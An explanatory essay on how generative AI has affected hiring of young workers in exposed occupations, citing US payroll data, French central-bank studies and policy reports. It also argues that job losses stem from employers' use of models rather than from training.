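Economists have no record, such as a payslip or download log, that proves AI took a job, so they compare occupations that AI could affect heavily with those it could not. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) used records from ADP, an American payroll company, for the same group of firms from January 2021 to June 2026. In any month, the study included between 3.5 and 5 million workers at these firms.

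Between ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two-fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the rest. Young people's employment in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others. Older workers showed no comparable gap, and total employment at the firms studied rose by 6%. Firms mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more.

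Fortune (2026) reports that economists at Google attributed an earlier version of these results to interest rates. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the gap kept widening long after rates peaked, and that it appears mainly where people use AI to automate tasks rather than to assist with them. But they don't claim to have shown that AI caused the gap. Part of it predates ChatGPT, it shrinks after allowing for education, and it is larger in ADP's data than in national surveys.

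The French evidence on hiring is similar. *Generative AI*, an October 2026 Banque de France study by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the fall at 75,000 contracts a year. However, fewer contracts were ending too, and firms that used AI heavily did not employ noticeably fewer people than others. If the number of people leaving a 100-person firm each year falls from 20 to 15 and the firm replaces them all, it still employs 100 people but hires five fewer a year.

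Other researchers have found similar effects on the hiring of young people in jobs exposed to AI in the United States and Britain, according to SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford. *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026), a paper from the French Treasury (DG Trésor), describes the effect on total employment as still uncertain, because AI can replace workers but can also raise productivity and with it the demand for labour.

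### Why job losses depend on use

Laboratories copy books and pay labellers to build a model, so the harm to authors and labellers occurs even if nobody ever uses the model. Employees lose work to a model only when an employer uses it. A firm that replaces ten clerks with a small downloadable model harms them as much as one that replaces them with a rented model such as Claude.

Scaling still matters indirectly, because it produces models that can do more kinds of work, and the laboratories need customers to use the models heavily to pay for scaling. But a halt to training would not stop employers from finding new uses for existing models. In a Banque de France survey of about 7,000 firms in early 2026, Genre and Parpais found that two-thirds of French firms with 20 or more employees already used generative AI. The firms expected it to reduce employment moderately over the next three years.

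Employers and their customers also share the gains, so it is harder to say who should compensate a displaced clerk than who should pay an author. In May 2025 Dario Amodei suggested that governments tax AI companies' revenue from their models at perhaps 3% and redistribute the money. At its third-quarter revenue pace, Anthropic would owe about $2 billion a year.
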